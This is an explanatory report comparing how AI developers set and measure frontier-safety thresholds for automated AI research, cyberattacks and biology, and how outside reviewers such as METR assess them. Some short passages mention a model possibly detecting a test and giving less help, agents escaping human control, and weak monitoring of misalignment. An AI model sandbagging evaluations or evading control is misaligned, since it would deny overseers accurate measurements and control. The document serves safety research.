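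### Tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided

OpenAI has published much more about individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish work that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
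|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. The agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

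These results clearly fall short of Google's automation level, which requires a model to do everything that any team does. If a project had five separate tasks and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. Human researchers also still supply most of the direction. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that, in the period to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

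It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has reached its own High level. By October, the average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. The September post announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, but several agents at that level, running without breaks, might help a researcher as much as one engineer would. In interviews, however, staff complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". An assessor could therefore put OpenAI at High based on the agents' hours, or below it based on their judgement.

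OpenAI doesn't appear to tie the figures to a threshold decision. The September post mentions the Preparedness Framework only to explain the restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities. The November report has sections on agent use, staff time, code, experiments and a capability index, but none on whether a model has reached High or Critical for self-improvement. OpenAI presents the measurements as a way to inform the public and move towards shared standards.

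The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's nearest equivalent figure, which is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and that agents finished alone. Readers therefore can't tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% which company is closer to automating its research.

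### A test based on the rate of progress

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a shared test that does not rely on tasks or surveys. The measure of harm they use for cyberattacks does not work for automated AI research, so they measure progress instead. A company would cross the threshold if, for at least three months, AI caused its progress to run at least five times as fast as the trend.

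The assessor first needs a measure of progress, for which they suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next step is to fit a trend to the company's past scores over a fixed period. The slope of that trend is the normal rate of progress, r₀. Finally, the assessor works out how fast the company moved from an earlier leading model to its latest one:

r = (new score − old score) / (time between the two models)

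The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5 × r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. If the previous model is less than three months older, the assessor uses an earlier one.

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Score | Role in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 122 | Start of the trend |
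| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 138 | End of the trend, 357 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | Earlier model, 134 days before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | Too recent, 61 days before Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | 161 | Latest model |

The trend is 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's scores rose 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the trend, well short of the fivefold threshold. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead raises the ratio only to 3.3. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

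A ratio of 2.7 is above Anthropic's factor of two, so the same result could meet one company's threshold while being far below another's. Anthropic could answer that its wording refers to a full year's progress and that 134 days are too few to judge by. METR's estimate, which covers about a year, was lower.

Anterola and colleagues chose the factor of five because they consider it the least demanding standard that all three companies have already accepted. They also show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can imply the same amount of extra progress. At twice the normal rate, a company gains an extra year of progress in one year. At five times the normal rate, it gains four extra months of progress every month, so it gains an extra year in three months.

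Even when the two thresholds require equal amounts of extra progress, a company can cross one without crossing the other. A company that runs at five times its normal rate for three months and at its normal rate for the other nine doubles its progress for the year, so it crosses both. One that runs steadily at double its normal rate crosses Anthropic's but never OpenAI's. The amounts are equal only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress.

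Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't identify what caused an acceleration, so a company that bought five times as many chips might cross the threshold without automating anything. They argue that such a rapid advance would deserve extra precautions anyway, because it would bring the other dangers closer too. That is a reasonable case for a different threshold, since the ones the companies wrote all require AI to have done the work.

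### Which years count as normal

The result can depend on which period the trend covers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, which is about when the trend Anterola and colleagues used for Mythos Preview starts. If the normal rate came from earlier years and was slower by the same proportion, the ratio of 2.7 would become 5.1, and Mythos Preview would cross the threshold with the same score.

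That calculation applies an industry-wide change to one company. nostalgebraist noted that progress in Anthropic's own models did not speed up in 2024. A trend fitted to Anthropic alone might therefore be much the same before and after that date, while a trend fitted to the best models from any company would change. Anterola and colleagues prefer each company's own trend but mention the industry's as an alternative.

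The baseline should be a fixed period, because a moving one would hide a steady acceleration, just as it can hide biological uplift. OpenAI already specifies 2024. Google's "historical rates" could mean any period, so two assessors at Google could disagree about the capability level just because they chose different periods.

### The test applied to OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different measure of progress and proposed that developers use it to inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

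Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

If loss replaces the capability index, OpenAI meets the test proposed by Anterola and colleagues. The ratio is above five and the faster decline lasted more than three months, based on METR's fitted slopes rather than a comparison of two particular models. The ratio is high partly because the old rate was close to zero. If the loss had fallen by 0.032 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.9, which is below the threshold.

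The old rate may also be a poor guide to what is normal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. On that account, the company was catching up, and a trend that included its bad years made the recovery look like a breakthrough. OpenAI's threshold makes this worse by using 2024 as the baseline. That year falls in the middle of the flat stretch, and with a baseline near zero, almost any improvement would be more than five times as fast.

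The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. The code sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though thezvi considers that unlikely.

### Loss and capability give different answers

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but o3's capability score was 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI's framework gives the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational" improvement, but that step would probably barely show on a loss curve.

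The reverse happened in 2026. The loss broke sharply from its trend, but two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note of December 5. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

The companies' wordings would therefore give different results for OpenAI's models depending on the measure.

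| Threshold | Judged by pretraining loss | Judged by capability indices |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crossed, if AI plausibly caused the change | Not crossed |
| Google, acceleration | Probably crossed, if use of AI caused the change | Probably not crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical (pace) | Crossed, if loss falling five times as fast counts as a generation in a fifth of the time | Not crossed |

Anthropic has the clearest reason to reject the first column, because its threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities" and loss is only one part of those. OpenAI's threshold refers to generations of models, which nobody has defined in terms of either measure. Google's refers to "AI progress", so its staff could defend either column.

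Capability indices don't fully agree with one another. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, a model that improved mainly at coding would look like a bigger advance on Anthropic's index. Coding is arguably the better guide to automated AI research because it is closer to the work that research involves.

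Models do not max out loss as they do benchmarks, but companies cannot yet compare their loss figures because they use different text samples and split text differently. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, gives Anthropic's own curve. Each company could track its own trend, as the rate-of-progress test requires, though outsiders would have to trust that the company had kept the sample out of its training data.

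Neither measure shows how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Their account makes it plausible that automation caused part of the latest fall in loss. Anthropic's wording requires it to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part, and OpenAI's requires the model to have caused the whole fivefold speed-up, which a few good suggestions from Codex would not establish.

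## Attempts to give AI developers a common reading

Anterola and colleagues proposed their test of research speed as part of a plan to give every AI developer the same minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure. A company could adopt a stricter threshold but not a weaker one, and outsiders could repeat the measurement. The researchers fear that without a shared minimum, one company can choose a lenient threshold while claiming the same commitments as its competitors, who then face pressure to follow.

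For dangers from people misusing a model, they use their expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × damage). They sum the additional harm from all kinds of attack and adjust the total for who can use the model.

### One attack worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals break into small companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. They can get in with a deceptive email, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 25% of the time. Both fail in 60% of attacks (80% × 75%), so the criminals get in 40% of the time. Once in, they have a 50% chance of taking control of the network. If they do, they have a 50% chance of locking the files before anyone stops them. An attack therefore succeeds 10% of the time (40% × 50% × 50%).

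A new model finds software flaws so well that this way in now works half the time. This raises the chance of getting in to 60% and the overall chance to 15%. The model also attracts more criminals.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly harm | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |

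The added harm is $800 million a year if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. Anterola and colleagues give that kind of release a multiplier of 1. A model that people can download gets a higher multiplier because users can remove its safeguards, and a model with restricted access gets a lower one.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 1.5 | $1.2 billion |
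| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $800 million |
| Vetted customers | 0.1 | $80 million |
| The company's own staff | 0.01 | $8 million |

If the limit were $1 billion, only the downloadable version would exceed it. Because the result depends on how the model is released, a company still needs a capability threshold to decide how closely to guard an unreleased model.

### Where the real numbers come from

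Anterola and colleagues begin with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that publicly releasing a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with the $1 billion figure in California's Senate Bill 53, although the statute applies that figure to damage from a single incident rather than a year's total. To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them.

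Many of the inputs are the researchers' own estimates, as they say repeatedly. They cite no source for the access multipliers, and they adjusted the starting figures for ten kinds of attack until the total came to $500 billion. They also leave out any benefit of AI to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crime, where the researchers think defenders already use AI most. Without that share, the added harm would still be about $18 billion.

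For these reasons, they make a strong claim only about public release, where the added harm would be about $13.6 billion, above the $1 billion limit, even if cybercrime cost just $100 billion a year. But this check varies only the cost of cybercrime. If their estimate of how much the model helps attackers were also 14 times too high, the added harm would fall below the limit. Experienced teams in the ammonia project often differed by far more than a factor of 14.

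### The floor for cyberattacks

The proposed cyber floor is based on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. Every company would use the same testing setup, let the model process 100 million tokens, and announce the number of attempts in advance. A model that completed the whole attack even once would cross the floor and need stronger safeguards.

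No model released before 2026 had crossed the floor's cut-off. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both crossed it in April 2026, so they would have needed stronger safeguards under the floor, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold of its own. Anterola and colleagues chose the cut-off partly because these two models had crossed it, so this result is weaker evidence for the floor than it seems. A fairer test would apply the floor to models they had not seen.

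The rule is meant to prevent a single lucky attempt from deciding the result, so it requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But it uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which puts the lower end above zero after even one success, so the precaution has no effect. For example, one completion in ten attempts gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.3%.

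Luck would decide many borderline cases. Suppose a model completes the attack 5% of the time. In ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance of completing it at least once. Two companies that each tested this model ten times would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time, despite using the same wording and the same test. With 30 attempts, the chance of crossing the threshold would rise to 79%, so companies need to agree on the number of attempts.

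A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, which takes at least three completions in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would have crossed this cut-off with the six completions in its later result. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below it with the two completions the institute first reported, but crossed it with the three the institute reported in May. Any cut-off will have cases like this, but companies could agree in advance to run more attempts when a result is close.

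Anterola and colleagues also propose higher steps for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that can break into hardened targets from start to finish. These steps matter more now that OpenAI has placed a model at its Critical level, since the leading models probably all meet the lowest step. Companies would need tests for the higher steps that are as widely accepted as the institute's simulation. The best candidate for testing whether models can find and exploit flaws is a set of 1,507 tasks drawn from real software.

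### Why biology has no floor yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to set a floor. They wanted a test that the leading models have not mastered, that more than one company accepts, and that covers the whole process from planning to use, but they found none that met all three conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a set of difficult virology questions on which the best models still have room to improve, but it covers only part of the laboratory work. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more of the process, but outsiders can't repeat them.

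The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. Experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The second figure is just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be due to chance. The model might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

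Cybersecurity researchers can check their estimates against records of real break-ins. Almost no sophisticated biological attacks of the kind the thresholds describe have succeeded in modern times, so nobody can check an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. Experts can only refine their guesses and put ranges around them.

Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future floor might apply when an attacker's chance of success more than doubles in a simulation combining experts' estimates, even after allowing for uncertainty. They would also require the improvement to come in the stages where attackers are most likely to fail, such as obtaining materials, because they think better planning alone would not change the overall chance.

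Their formula contradicts that last point. It multiplies the stages' chances of success, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. If planning improves from 50% to 100%, an attacker's chance doubles however hard the other stages are. A better reason to watch the hard stages is that they have more room to improve. A stage that succeeds 1% of the time could become a hundred times as likely to succeed, while planning at 50% can only double.

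### Testing one another's models

Companies could also learn how far their readings differ by assessing the same model, as banks do with identical portfolios. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites the exercise as a kind of collaboration that could help companies judge competitors' models.

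The two companies mostly tested how the models behave rather than what they are capable of. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's test of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes.

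Whether declining to answer is better than guessing depends on what the tester values, so two testers could reach different verdicts from the same results. Neither company asked whether the other's model had crossed a capability threshold. They also appear to have published only one round of testing, so it is unclear whether a second would have brought their methods closer together.

An international network of government AI safety institutes has run joint tests since November 2024, when several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 the network tested two other models in ten languages, and then examined AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The organisers of the agent tests mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, not to judge the models. Because the models and subjects changed between exercises, the results can't show whether the institutes came to agree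 more with practice.

There appears to be no published exercise in which several developers used the same evidence to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Such an exercise would be fairly easy to arrange with an older model, because its test records are less commercially sensitive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each grade the model from the same records under their own frameworks, then grade it again under one company's framework. Differences that disappeared in the second round would be due to the frameworks' wording, while any that remained would be due to the companies' judgement.

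METR has instead tried having one assessor examine several developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise, run between February 16 and March 16, 2026, that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape human control. A single assessor can apply the same standard to all four companies, which makes their results easier to compare. But the exercise can't show whether the companies would have graded one another in the same way.

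### The same verdict for different reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the longest series of second opinions. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's verdicts can be compared with Anthropic's in three reviews from 2026.

| Review | Anthropic's verdict | METR's verdict | Main disagreement |
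|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Very low risk | Very low risk | Whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough |
| October, misalignment | Low risk | Low risk, as a best guess | Why the risk was low |
| November, automated research | Low risk | Low risk | Whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold |

In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's verdict if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field since its release. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

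The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment on eight claims. Some concern the model's abilities, for example that it is unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern its aims, or the safeguards that would limit the damage if those aims were bad. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

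In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the verdict, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

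Because METR and Anthropic have different reasons for calling the risk low, they could disagree about a more capable model even if neither changed its reasoning. Greater capability would weaken METR's main reason but might leave Anthropic's arguments about aims and safeguards intact. Similarly, two firms that rate a car hazard ASIL C for different reasons could disagree after the carmaker changes the vehicle.

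Access to evidence also mattered. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who saw only the public version might have agreed with Anthropic for reasons that the omitted examples undermine.

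The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and knew the company's answer before giving their own. The engineers who checked the SAFARI ratings had the same problem. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR criticised Anthropic in all three reviews, which suggests that it was not simply deferring to the company.

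More access to evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. METR had extensive private data on Anthropic's research, but found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Whether outside graders agree

Other organisations grade the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

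The Future of Life Institute also placed Anthropic first in 2025, with a C+ in its AI Safety Index. The two graders agree on who leads, but this is weak evidence of reliability because they assess different things. The institute uses 33 indicators to judge companies' safety practices as a whole, while Stelling and colleagues judge only what is in the frameworks. For the same reason, the marks can't be compared to see whether a C+ is more generous than 34%.

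A proper test would have two teams score the same frameworks on the same criteria without seeing each other's scores, but no such test appears to be public. Stelling and colleagues made one easier to run by publishing a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Another team could score a sample from the same quotations without seeing the published scores, then calculate how often the two teams agreed. New graders could also use the published reasons as worked examples.

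Some disagreement is likely, because Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, and experts have already classified Google's cyber threshold in two different ways. Even perfect agreement would not mean that companies grade their models consistently, since the scores cover only whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it.

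### Clauses about competitors

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that six companies' frameworks had clauses, stated or implied, that let the company take its competitors into account. Some of these clauses affect whether a model crosses a threshold, and others affect only the safeguards that follow.

| Company | What a competitor's model could affect | How |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The grade | Only help beyond existing public tools counts, and those tools may include other models |
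| Meta | The grade | A model is critical only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | The grade | Staff consider how much the model adds to current tools, including downloadable models |
| Anthropic | The safeguards | It might lower them if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection |
| Google | The security level | It may lower the level if similar public models have weaker security |
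| OpenAI | The safeguards | It may adjust them if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection |

A clause that affects a model's classification can prevent a common reading even when everyone agrees about the model. Suppose two companies use Meta's wording and release equally capable models on the same day. Each could argue that its own model is not critical because attackers would have succeeded with the other's. Williams and colleagues compare such reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have caused the disease anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

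The clauses about safeguards don't change a model's grade, but they change how much protection the grade implies. Two models could both be rated High while one has much weaker protection because its developer cited a careless rival. OpenAI sets the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows a large drop. On an invented protection scale from 0 to 10, a company could go from 8 to 3 if its rival were at 2.

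These clauses are reasonable in principle because strict safeguards may prevent few attacks when a rival's equally capable model has none. Williams and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that companies can tell when it applies. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its hidden safeguards work, yet companies often struggle to answer those questions about their own models.

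Attackers would also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Other dangers increase with every new release. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, and higher if they can help each other.

Small increases in risk can also compound. If five companies in turn each make a change that raises total risk by 10%, and each considers that acceptable, total risk rises by 61%. Williams and colleagues note that other industries do not reason this way, because no airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by citing a competitor's fatal crashes.

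Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now promises certain protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its competitors do but makes other commitments more flexible. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that version 3 of the policy abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

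A common minimum standard would have to prevent companies from citing rivals either to lower a model's risk grade or to weaken its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues measure harm against a world without AI, so a rival's release could not lower the grade. But if the standard fixed only the grade, companies could still agree that a model is dangerous and then cite one another to justify weaker safeguards, so the standard would need to set minimum safeguards too.

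### The case for keeping some variety

Companies that use the same test can all miss the same danger. The simulated network in the proposed cyber floor has no active defenders, so a model that was excellent at avoiding detection but slow at the 32-step attack would stay below the floor at every company.

Common tests also become less useful as models improve. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that several companies used, once separated strong models from weak ones. Anterola and colleagues rejected it for their floor because the best models now solve about 93% of it. If companies had built a shared threshold around Cybench in 2024, they might now be negotiating a replacement while each new model passed the old test. A company working alone can replace a test in a week, but it can also replace one because its results are inconvenient.

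A minimum standard may become the level that every company aims for, because a company with a stricter threshold pays for safeguards its rivals can skip. That company might use the competitor clauses to justify relaxing its threshold to match theirs.

The framework scores are the best evidence that variety is useful. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting all the best practices found among the twelve frameworks would score 54%, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the actual leader. If every company had copied Anthropic's framework, the industry would have lost the better practices that other companies had developed.

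But companies can't tell which of their methods is better unless they try them on the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their different figures on automated research for years without learning which is the better warning of danger. A company could run the common test alongside its own and publish both results. If its own method repeatedly found dangers that the common test missed, other companies would have a reason to adopt it, and the shared minimum standard could change as they did.
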